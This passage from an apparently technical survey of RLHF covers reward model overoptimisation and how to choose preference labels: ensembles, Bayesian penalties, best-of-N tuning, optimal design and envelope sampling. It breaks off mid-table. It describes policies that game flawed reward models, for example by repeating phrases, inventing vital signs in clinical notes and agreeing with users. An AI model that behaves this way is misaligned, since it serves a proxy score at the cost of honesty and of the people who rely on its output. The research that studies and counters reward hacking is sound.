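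Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of reward models n grows, training on their average approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a loss that shrinks as 1/√n. But they assume that the reward models' errors average zero for every response. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4. The root-mean-square error is then 0.50 for one model and 0.35 for an average of five, and it never falls below 0.30 however many are averaged. Disagreement between the models doesn't measure the shared part. If all five overrate long answers equally, that error doesn't make their scores differ, so a variance penalty doesn't correct it.

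Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all members made some of the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they are much more expensive to build.

### Bayesian reward models

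A Bayesian reward model estimates the uncertainty of its scores from a single fit. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model fitted in the usual way, by training a small set of added weights, and measures how sharply the fit to the labels worsens as these weights change. Weights that can change a lot without making the fit much worse are uncertain, and a score that depends heavily on them has a large variance. The final score is the original score minus a multiple of this variance or its square root.

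This method, called a Laplace approximation, leaves the average score unchanged, so only the penalty makes the optimisation more cautious. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses, the penalty considerably reduced overoptimisation. An ensemble also did much better than a single unpenalised model, and the two methods can be combined.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a response that such a penalty should discourage. A policy trained too long by reinforcement learning was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It answered with repeated phrases about quality and compliance, which the reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

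Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty using only the features in the reward model's last layer. They treat a response's reward as uncertain if the response's features differ from those of the labelled responses. This takes less memory than an ensemble, which requires keeping several reward models in memory during training.

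They also apply the penalty to the policy as a whole. Suppose the weight on length could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, and half of a policy's responses are one unit longer than average and half are one unit shorter. Penalising each response separately subtracts 0.1 from every response's reward, although the weight can't be both too high and too low. Using the single worst weight for the whole policy gives no penalty, because the errors cancel. In evaluations that involved people, this method did better than standard reinforcement learning on dialogue and summarisation.

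*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies a Bayesian approach to reward models that estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. Like ensembles, Bayesian methods measure uncertainty given the labels and the form of the model, so they don't detect labellers' systematic mistakes.

### Finding the peak directly

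Instead of modelling uncertainty, a developer can look for the point at which true reward starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that would make this search easy. Under the theorem, average true reward has at most one turning point as N increases in best-of-N, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers any bounded true reward and any family of policies that shifts steadily towards higher estimated rewards in a certain technical sense.

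The last condition is too broad. Suppose true reward is either 0 or 1 and depends on where a response ranks by estimated reward:

| Rank by estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|
| Top 0.001% | 1 |
| Next, down to the top 0.1% | 0 |
| Next, down to the top 10% | 1 |
| The rest | 0 |

The average true reward of best-of-N is 0.10 at N = 1, 0.95 at N = 50, 0.10 at N = 10,000 and 1.00 at N = 1,000,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if average true reward has at most one turning point as estimated reward increases. This condition is plausible for a reward model that ranks ordinary responses well and fails only on those it scores highest.

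Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of responses with both estimated and true rewards, and converts each estimated reward to u, the share of responses that it beats. It then finds the N at which a small increase would no longer change average true reward, which is where the average of

true reward × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1)

equals zero. In the one-in-1,000 example, this gives an N of about 80.

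HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). This lets a developer draw many responses without always taking the one with the highest score. In one test, the researchers made estimated reward misleading for the top 5% of responses to a prompt. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also tested reward models fitted to between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. Where true reward rose and then fell, the tuned version stayed at the peak. Where the reward model conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting was β = 0, which means not using the reward model.

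HedgeTune is hard to use because it needs true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as a judge instead, but that judge's errors then affect the tuning. Human labels can also be used, and tuning one number takes far fewer of them than fitting a reward model. With 400 comparisons between best-of-N and the base policy, the estimated win rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so testing five values of N at that precision would take 2,000 labels.

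## Do the usual rules for choosing comparisons reduce regret?

Most published rules for choosing which pairs to label come from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with planning measurements to estimate a model's parameters as accurately as possible. These rules treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, usually the last layer of a language model, and select pairs to reduce the errors in the weights. Reducing those errors lowers regret only if they would have led to a worse choice.

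### What one comparison adds

Let z be the difference between two responses' features, and p the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues give the information that one label adds as

p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

where zzᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢ times zⱼ. The sum over all M labels is the information matrix, I. With enough labels, the estimated reward difference between any two responses has a variance of about

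xᵀ I⁻¹ x

where x is the difference between their features.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when labellers are evenly split. It falls to 0.105 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. One label on an evenly split pair therefore narrows the estimate of the gap as much as about 38 labels on a pair with a gap of 5. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to chess, where we learn little about either player's strength from a match between a world champion and a beginner.

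A two-feature example shows how the choice of pairs matters. The true weights are 2 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, and there are 1,000 labels. In 990 of the labelled pairs, one response is a unit more accurate and also a unit longer. In the other ten, the responses differ only in length, by one unit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.090 for the first kind of pair and 0.248 for the second, so the information matrix is

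| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Length | 88.9 | 91.4 |

Inverting it gives a standard error of 0.11 for the sum of the two weights, but 0.64 for each weight alone, which is three times the true weight on length. The reward model can judge responses that are both longer and more accurate, but we can't tell from the labels which of the two properties people liked.

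The information from a label also depends on who provides it. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each labeller has a reliability b that multiplies the reward gap, as attention did in Xing's model. One label then provides information b²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, with p calculated from the multiplied gap, so a more reliable labeller is not always more informative. A labeller with b = 2 provides four times as much information as one with b = 1 on a near-tie, but only about a fifth as much on a pair with a gap of 3. Some methods therefore choose the pair and the labeller together.

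### Three classical designs

A design specifies what share of the labels each pair should get. Write I for the information matrix that a design produces.

- D-optimal design maximises the determinant of I. This minimises the volume of the region in which the weights plausibly lie, so it controls the overall error in the weights.
- G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀI⁻¹x over all pairs in the pool. It controls the error in the least certain reward difference.
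- XY-optimal design is for finding the best of several options. If two options have features x₁ and x₂, it minimises the largest value of (x₁ − x₂)ᵀI⁻¹(x₁ − x₂) ÷ (difference in true value)² over all pairs of options. It controls the risk of confusing one option with another.

To compare them, keep the weights of 2 and 0.2, but let the labellers compare a plain response either with one that is a unit more accurate or with one that is a unit longer. For XY-optimal design, the final choice is between the accurate response and the long one. The designs divide 1,000 labels as follows:

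| Design | Accuracy pairs | Length pairs | Standard error, accuracy | Standard error, length | Standard error, accurate minus long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 500 | 500 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| G-optimal | 702 | 298 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.165 |
| XY-optimal | 606 | 394 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.161 |

G-optimal design gives more labels to the accuracy pairs because each of those labels is less informative. If p(1 − p) were the same for every pair, the D- and G-optimal designs would be identical, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. Many methods for preference labels leave out p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown rewards, and so can use this result.

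A batch of pairs also needs variety. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, explain that choosing the individually most informative pairs tends to produce a batch of near-copies, whose labels largely repeat one another. D-optimal design avoids this when it scores the whole batch, because with two or more features the determinant is zero if every pair has the same feature difference.

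### What these designs guarantee about regret

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) chooses all M pairs before collecting any labels, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. It then fits the weights to the labels and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. It measures performance by the largest regret on any prompt. The paper argues that this is a better target than the probability of finding the best response, because the difference in reward between the best two responses can be arbitrarily small.

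With d features and M labels, where M is at least d², they prove that the expected regret is at most proportional to d/√M, ignoring logarithms. With 16 or more features, no method can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√M, however it chooses pairs. The constants are very loose. With 100 features and a million labels, the upper bound is about 10 and the lower bound is 0.0002, while regret in their setting can't exceed 2.

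The guarantee requires access to the whole pool from the start. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair for each before seeing the next, then for some sequences no method's worst-prompt regret goes to zero.

APO, the method in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), labels one pair at a time, always choosing the pair whose estimated reward difference is least certain. Its worst-prompt regret is about d/√M times the square root of the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If rewards can differ by 5, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) is about 150.

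They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, the better and worse responses have the same feature difference for every prompt but one, where a second feature also matters. A small random sample will probably miss this unusual prompt. If it does, the fitted model puts all its weight on the first feature and picks the wrong response to that prompt. APO would label the unusual prompt by its second query, because that comparison would be the least certain.

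This result depends on judging a method by its worst prompt. With a million prompts and 10,000 random labels, the failure has a probability of at least 98% and reduces the reward on the unusual prompt by 13.8. The other prompts have no regret, so the average regret is about 0.00001. The example is a good argument against random labelling if a mistake on the unusual prompt could be disastrous, but a weak one if all prompts matter equally.

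Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use D-optimal design without the factor p(1 − p) and extend it to rankings of more than two responses. They bound the largest squared prediction error, which falls as d²/M for pairs, and the number of pairs that the reward model misorders. Neither quantity is regret, and the count of misordered pairs gives reversing a gap of 0.01 the same weight as reversing a gap of 3. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be optimal for ranking.

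They also prove that, for d features, an optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions. One of their experiments has 36 features, so the design needs at most 666 of the 2,000 available questions, with repeated labels on each. Concentrating the labels this way is efficient if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but if it isn't, the unused questions might have revealed that.

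### Testing the rules on language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two Anthropic conversation datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, they took 500 prompts with ten responses each and used a rule to select up to 1,000 of 20,000 possible pairs. An existing reward model acted as the gold model and supplied the labels. They then retrained a small neural network that used text representations from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B.

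Because the network's features change during training, they applied the design formulas to its last layer and recalculated them each round. Besides D-optimal design, the rules included:

- a version of D-optimal design that counts the information from earlier rounds
- D-optimal design without the factor p(1 − p)
- choosing the pairs that the model considers closest to a tie
- choosing the pairs with the largest estimated gap
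- choosing a small set of pairs that would give nearly the same fit as the whole pool
- BatchBALD, a Bayesian method that chooses the labels expected to reveal most about the model's parameters.

The two versions of D-optimal design with the factor p(1 − p) did best across the datasets and language models, and their results varied less between runs. Reward models trained on the comparisons they selected ranked 500 responses to each test prompt more accurately, and best-of-500 sampling with those models achieved a higher gold reward. Gold reward is much closer to regret than ranking accuracy is. Shen and colleagues plot the margins as curves but don't state a typical size. The same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work when human labellers make systematic mistakes.

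D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. In most cases, comparing responses to different prompts also helped, although some of the information in these labels seems to be about differences between prompts, which can't affect best-of-N. It may have helped because responses to different prompts differ in more features, so each label provides more information about the weights. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully studied how well these last-layer approximations work for deep reward models.

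### Labelling near-ties first

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the classical designs consider only how uncertain a reward difference is, not how far it is from zero. If the plausible range for a gap is 2 to 6, the range is wide, but the first response is better throughout it. If the range is −0.2 to 0.4, the range is narrow, but the order is still in doubt. They therefore choose the design that minimises the largest value of

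standard error of the reward difference ÷ size of the true reward difference

over all pairs in the pool. Unlike XY-optimal design, which compares options to find one winner, this rule aims to get the order right within every pair.

The true gaps are unknown, so their algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal batch, estimates the gaps, and drops pairs whose estimated gap is clearly large enough. It then halves the threshold and repeats. At the end, it collects fresh labels for every pair selected in these rounds, because the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for data chosen in response to earlier labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

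Let ρ be the smallest value of the largest squared ratio that any design can achieve. Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, their algorithm orders every pair correctly after a number of labels proportional to ρ, ignoring logarithms and terms that grow more slowly as the smallest gap shrinks. They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any method needs. If no true gap exceeds 4, the ρ term is at most about seven times this limit, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory excludes exact ties, which no number of labels could settle.

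They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always labels the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. To show the advantage of their rule over labelling the widest interval, they consider d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. All the gaps are 1 except one, which is ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordering every pair takes d/ε² labels with the widest-interval rule and d + 1/ε² with theirs. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

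### Is a near-tie worth the labels?

Zhao and Jun object to worst-prompt regret for two reasons. The existing guarantees describe only the hardest possible problem, so they can't show when a particular problem is easy. Regret also doesn't depend on the order of responses below the best one. A reward model that correctly puts response 1 first but reverses responses 2 and 3 has zero regret, although it would be less useful for other purposes.

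The criticism of worst cases is fair, as the example with a million prompts shows, but averaging regret over prompts also solves that problem. Near-ties are a poor target if the goal is to reduce regret. Finding out which of two responses is better takes about 100 times as many labels when the gap between them is 0.1 as when it is 1, and a mistake causes a tenth as much regret. Pair A in the earlier discussion of the value of information was a poor choice for the same reason.

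Take the example with 99 gaps of 1 and one gap of 0.1, and suppose people face each choice equally often. If the labeller's majority decides each pair, with ties broken at random, the results are:

| Total labels | Split | Labels per clear pair | Labels on the near-tie | Chance that all 100 are right | Total expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Equal | 20 | 20 | 13% | 1.54 |
| 2,000 | By Zhao and Jun's ratio | 11 | 911 | 1% | 4.77 |
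| 10,000 | Equal | 100 | 100 | 69% | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | By Zhao and Jun's ratio | 56 | 4,456 | 99% | 0.013 |

The ratio rule works well only when labels are plentiful. With 2,000 labels, it triples the regret, because it puts 911 of them on the near-tie and leaves too few for the clear pairs. Guessing on the near-tie would add only 0.05 to the regret on average, so the labels there can't reduce it by more than that. With 10,000 labels, the clear pairs are almost certainly right under either split, and the near-tie is the main source of the remaining regret.

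The greedy rule is much less extreme, because every confidence interval is wide at the start. With 2,000 labels and 95% confidence, it would put about 20 labels on each clear pair and 28 on the near-tie, if it used Zhao and Jun's formula for the intervals and the estimated gaps were correct. It moves towards near-ties only after it has mostly settled the larger gaps.

The order of lower-ranked responses can matter even when only the chosen response counts. In best-of-N, response 1 may not be among the draws, and reversing responses 2 and 3 then leads to the wrong choice. But the loss is only the gap between them, and averaging regret over possible draws includes that loss. Someone who reuses the reward model for a new purpose, such as ranking answers for a reader, has a stronger reason to want a complete order.

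Training a policy with a KL penalty requires more than the right order, because the policy depends on the size of each gap. Consider two responses that the base policy produces equally often, with β = 1:

| True gap | Estimated gap | Order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | Wrong | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Right | 0.52 |

If we chose comparisons only to get the order right, we would keep labelling the first pair and stop labelling the second as soon as its order was clear. D- and G-optimal designs suit this kind of training better because they reduce errors in the sizes of the gaps, but they don't account for how often the optimised policy will produce each response.

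### Comparisons with random labelling

Random labelling is the natural baseline because it needs no planning. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, on Anthropic's data, their design needed 300 labels to order as many pairs correctly as random selection and the other closest methods did with 1,000. But they generated the labels from a linear reward model fitted to the same features, so the design's assumptions held exactly.

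Das and colleagues also tested the optimised policy, using film reviews and labels from a sentiment classifier. A reward model fitted to 250 pairs chosen by APO was more accurate than one fitted to 2,000 random pairs. They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to 500 APO pairs. The resulting policy beat one based on 2,000 random pairs 60% of the time, according to the same classifier.

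They got the same 60% win rate with the language model Gemma 2B and human labels from Anthropic's dataset, using 2,000 pairs for each method. Another reward model judged the responses. However, they built the pool so that over half of its 8,000 pairs were near-ties according to that reward model, and they acknowledge that this made random selection more likely to do badly. The result therefore doesn't show how much APO would help with an ordinary pool.

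Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on human labels from the same Anthropic dataset, using 50 random splits. They kept the language model fixed and fitted only the final weights. Reward models trained with their rule predicted the remaining human labels more accurately than models trained with random selection, APO, D-optimal design or two other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly. Choosing only the pairs closest to a tie did worse early but nearly caught up later.

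They also used the reward models for best-of-8 sampling on 1,000 new prompts and had two larger reward models score the chosen responses. The greedy rule had better average results than all five alternatives at all three label budgets. But some confidence intervals included zero, so those improvements may not be real. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

Each pair in the Anthropic data had one fixed label, so labelling a near-tie again couldn't correct a labeller's mistake. A developer who can buy several independent labels for a pair might get different results.

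Zhao and Jun tested the ratio design only on artificial data, with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of more pairs than any of the five alternatives. Choosing only the pairs closest to a tie did far worse than every other method. The hard pairs all depended on nearly the same combination of features, so this rule used most of its labels on them and left many easy pairs uncertain. Targeting near-ties can be useful, but only if the rule also measures how much is already known about them.

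People did not judge the final responses in any of these experiments. The two that used human labels scored the responses with reward models, which may share errors with the ones being tested.

Rules that rely on estimated gaps can also miss the most damaging errors. In the one-in-1,000 example, a bad response has an estimated reward of 5 and a true reward of −2. If it is paired with an ordinary response that the model correctly scores at 0, the estimated gap is 5. D-optimal design then gives a label on this pair 1/38 of the weight of a label on a tie with the same feature difference, and the greedy rule subtracts 5 from the pair's priority. Yet about 88% of labellers would prefer the ordinary response, so a single label would probably contradict the reward model. The designs that ignore p(1 − p) don't penalise the pair for its large estimated gap, but they would select it only if its features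 were unusual.

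## Should labels be bought where the optimised policy will go?

In the one-in-1,000 example, only one in 500 random pairs of base-policy responses compares a bad response with an ordinary one. After exact training at β = 2, 75% of the policy's responses are bad, and about three in eight pairs do. So a few labels on the optimised policy's responses would expose an error that several hundred labels on base-policy responses could miss.

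A developer can't sample from the optimised policy before fitting a reward model, and correcting the reward model changes the optimised policy. So the most useful labels depend on where the policy ends up, which depends on the labels. Developers usually deal with this by buying labels in rounds.

### Labelling in rounds

In iterated labelling, people compare responses from the current policy, then developers refit the reward model and train the policy again. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this within a single training run, refitting the reward model 19 times. Three-quarters of the labels added after the initial batch were bought in the first half of training. Labelling during training was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks such as matching a style.

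Meta collects labels in larger rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new policy's responses, so Meta collected labels on the latest model's responses before each new round of training. The labels arrived in weekly batches and totalled 1.4 million comparisons, which would cost about $1.8 million at Banerjee and colleagues' reported price of $1.30 per comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with new preference labels in each. Meta fitted each reward model to all the labels collected so far.

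The best evidence that it matters which responses are labelled comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares two policies trained with the same settings and the same number of labels. One reward model used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses selected by best-of-N, and 15,000 of responses from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This was only one pair of training runs, but people judged the final responses, which is rare in this literature.

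Later rounds get harder because the responses are better and more difficult to tell apart. In the same work, a reward model fitted to all the data predicted 74% of choices between early models' responses but only 67% between responses from the trained policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected labels on several versions of the policy at once.

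*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, with a gold model labelling preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The gap between estimated and true reward narrowed with each round, but improvements levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained. Fitting the reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best, but the pooled data were also four times as large, so this comparison mixes the effect of where the labels were collected with the effect of having more of them. Using only the latest round's labels is a fairer test, because it involves no more labels than the first round. It still largely prevented the collapse in true reward that the first-round policy suffered beyond about 200 nats.

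Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the base policy was safest. When they continued from the previous round's policy, improving the reward model with new labels often failed to undo the damage from earlier overoptimisation.

Labelling in rounds can continue for a long time in a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chat models, each built with fresh data from users and annotators. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests. Meta didn't test a version trained on old labels, so the results don't show how much the fresh labels contributed. Engagement may also differ from what users would judge to be good.

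### What the current policy's responses leave out

Labels on the current policy's responses expose overrated responses, because the policy produces them often, but are much less useful for finding underrated ones. Suppose we reverse the error in the one-in-1,000 example, so that the rare responses have a true reward of 5 and an estimated reward of −2. Training on the true reward at β = 1 would raise their share from 0.1% to 8.3%. Training on the estimated reward instead lowers it to about one in 12,000, so we are less likely to label one of these responses if we sample from the optimised policy than if we sample from the base policy.

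*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that, in iterated labelling generally, ordinary sampling may never find the best response if the policy gives it a tiny probability, however many rounds the developer pays for.

One remedy is to be optimistic while collecting labels. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called VPO, which fits the reward model by minimising

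misfit to the labels − α × value of the best policy under this reward

where α is a positive weight. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, the method picks the one under which some policy could do better. The policy then tries responses that might be excellent, and people compare them. This is the opposite of the pessimism that helps when no more labels are coming. Optimism is less risky during data collection because the next round of labels can correct a mistake, but a developer wouldn't want to deploy a policy that is still testing hopeful guesses.

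### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to follow the policy without buying any new labels. If a network can't match the true reward everywhere, the usual fit makes it most accurate on the kinds of pairs that the base policy often produces. They refit it to the same labels but give each pair the weight

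w(response 1) × w(response 2)

where w is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The refitted model is then most accurate on pairs that the current policy often produces.

With unlimited labels, this reweighting provably gives the best reward model of its type for the current policy's responses. With M labels, the bound on the remaining loss is typically proportional to W/√M, where W is the largest weight. If some responses become ten times as probable, W can reach 100, and keeping the same bound then requires 10,000 times as many labels. Reweighting also provides no information about kinds of response missing from the labelled pairs.

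To avoid such extreme weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise every weight to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments. A pair that has become a million times as probable then counts at most 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed, so the weights are nearly equal.

The full method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on summarisation, with a win rate against reference summaries of 73.6% compared with 62.9%, as scored by a gold model. But it also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the base policy. In a single-run breakdown, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with only the penalty changed, and 71.7% with the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't involve refitting the reward model. Because the weights were so flat, reweighting probably doesn't explain much of the rest.

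### One batch for many possible policies

Dandapanthula and colleagues look for a single batch of labels that would be useful wherever the policy ends up. They start with a judge, which can be any cheap source of scores, such as a reward model or a language model with a scoring guide. Experts score M responses, and the developer uses these scores to correct the judge, then trains the policy against the corrected judge. The developer has to choose the query distribution, from which the M responses are drawn.

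Their regret bound multiplies the error variance under the query distribution by a coverage factor. This factor is large if the trained policy or the ideal policy often produces responses that the query distribution rarely includes. Nobody knows these policies in advance, because they depend on the true reward and on the labels. Envelope sampling therefore considers every plausible reward function and the policy that each would produce. For each response, the envelope is the highest probability that any of these policies gives it.

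Suppose there are three responses and two plausible policies:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Envelope | Query distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The envelope sums to 1.7, so dividing it by 1.7 gives a query distribution. No response is then more than 1.7 times as probable under either policy as under the query distribution. If the developer had instead drawn queries from policy 1 and training had led to policy 2, Y would have been 8 times as probable under policy 2 as under the query distribution.

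No query distribution can have a worst-case factor below 1.7. The largest ratio of envelope to query probability is at least the average ratio weighted by the query probabilities, and that average equals the sum of the envelope, 1.7. The normalised envelope reaches this minimum because its ratio is the same for every response.

For language models, Dandapanthula and colleagues define the plausible rewards as the judge's scores plus a correction. Under the policy optimised against the uncorrected judge, the correction must have a standard deviation of at most v, and its values for any two responses must differ by at most S. If q is a response's probability under this judge-optimised policy, then

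envelope = q / (q + (1 − q) × exp(−βσ))

where σ is the smaller of v/√(q(1 − q)) and S. The formula is this simple because the plausible reward that most favours a response raises its score by σ and leaves all other scores unchanged.

With β = 1, v = 1.5 and S = 3, a response with q = 0.5 has an envelope value of 0.95, or 1.9 times q, and a response with q = 0.001 has an envelope value of 0.020, or 20 times q. The envelope is therefore still higher for responses that are likely under the judge-optimised policy, but it exceeds q by a larger factor for rare ones.

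Rejection sampling draws from this distribution. The program generates a response from the judge-optimised policy, calculates q from the language model's token probabilities, and accepts the response with probability

(envelope / q) × exp(−βS)

In the example, rejection sampling accepts 98% of draws with q = 0.001 and 9.5% of draws with q = 0.5. When βS is large, it may reject nearly every draw. The alternative is to train a policy on the judge's score plus a bonus of log(envelope / q)/β. That policy's responses follow the envelope distribution, which Dandapanthula and colleagues confirmed numerically, but only in problems small enough to list every output.

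### How many labels it takes to find rare bad outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues compare query distributions in a model with one good output and L bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge scores the bad outputs above the good one. The base policy produces a bad output with probability p, and each of the L bad outputs is equally likely. Each label corrects the judge only on the output that the expert scored, so the developer has to find all L bad outputs.

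With L = 100 and p = 0.01, seeing all 100 bad outputs would take 519 draws on average if every draw were bad, because late draws mostly repeat earlier ones. Only one base-policy draw in 100 is bad, so base-policy queries need about 51,900 labels on average. If optimisation is strong enough, each bad output has a probability between 1/202 and 1/100 under the envelope, so envelope queries need between 519 and 1,048 labels on average.

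In general, the number of labels needed to find every bad output grows as (L/p) log L for base-policy queries and as L log L for envelope queries. No query distribution can improve on L log L by more than a constant factor. However, the judge-optimised policy does as well as the envelope here. Under the same conditions, it gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/200, so finding them all takes at most 1,037 labels on average.

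In the model, a label on one output gives no information about the others. With a real reward model, a label on one bad output would also change the scores of similar ones, so far fewer labels might be enough. A developer who draws queries from the base policy would still need 100 draws on average to get the first bad output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also simulated the model with 5, 9 or 17 outputs, four of them bad. The bad outputs together made up 1% of the base policy's output. The judge scored all four at 6 in one version, and at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 in another. At β = 2, the regret from using the uncorrected judge was about 3.3 when the scores were equal and 4.0 when they were unequal, and base-policy labels hardly reduced it.

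With 64 envelope labels, regret fell by at least 3.0 in the equal version and 3.7 in the unequal one, whatever the number of outputs. With 16 labels, the results depended on how many harmless outputs there were. In the unequal version with five outputs, regret fell by more than 90%, but in the equal version with 17 outputs, envelope labels did no better than base-policy labels. The envelope gives extra weight to every rare output, so some of the labels go to harmless ones. The simulation set v and S using the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't know.

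Labels from the judge-optimised policy did badly in the unequal version, leaving regret above 3.4 at every budget. That policy almost always produced the output with a score of 8, so the labels corrected one error and left the other three. Iterated labelling would optimise the policy again after each round of labels. Once the output that scores 8 is corrected, the new policy produces the second erroneous output about 96% of the time. After that correction, the third appears about half of the time, and then the fourth about 5% of the time. A few labels per round would find all four, but each round requires another optimisation, whereas envelope sampling can find several errors in one batch.

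### Clinical notes and agreement with the user

In their larger experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. Qwen3-8B, the judge, scored the notes for completeness. Because its scoring guide rewarded documented vital signs, it overrated notes with invented ones. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

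GPT-5.6 Terra took the place of expert physicians and scored eight notes from each query distribution. Another model used these scores to rewrite the judge's guide, and direct preference optimisation then trained Qwen3-4B on the new judge's preferences. The table shows averages over three runs, with quality as rated by GPT-5.6 Terra on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the eight notes | Quality after 64 updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality after 128 updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
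|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Base policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge-optimised policy | 0.680 | 0.5% | – | – |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Eight labels prevented most of the damage when they came from envelope notes. Both guides warned against unsupported vital signs, but any invented set of numbers scored zero under the guide based on envelope notes, whereas the guide based on base-policy notes only capped or reduced the score. Training with envelope labels mainly avoided harm, since the final quality was barely above that of the untrained model. An earlier run with older models gave similar results. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 17.4% with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

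Labelling the judge-optimised policy's own notes worked at least as well as envelope sampling, and the two methods selected 17 of the same 24 notes over the three runs. Such overlap is to be expected. The quality scores lay between 0 and 1, so an S of 2 would allow for any possible error. With β = 10 in the envelope formula, an S of 2 affects only responses with a probability of around two in a billion or more, and a full-length note is almost certainly less probable than that. The envelope would then be nearly identical to the judge-optimised policy and would handle underrated responses just as poorly. To get a distinct distribution, Dandapanthula and colleagues chose S, up to a limit of 256, so that the sampler accepted about 80% of draws. S was therefore a tuning parameter in this experiment, not a belief about how wrong the judge might be.

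The other experiment is the trivia test, in which optimising against a judge that rewards agreement with the user would raise the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. It covered 58 questions with two possible answers each, and a label corrected the judge on one answer. After correction, the error rates were:

| Source of labels | 64 labels | 256 labels | Average number of draws to find all 116 answers |
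|---|---|---|---|
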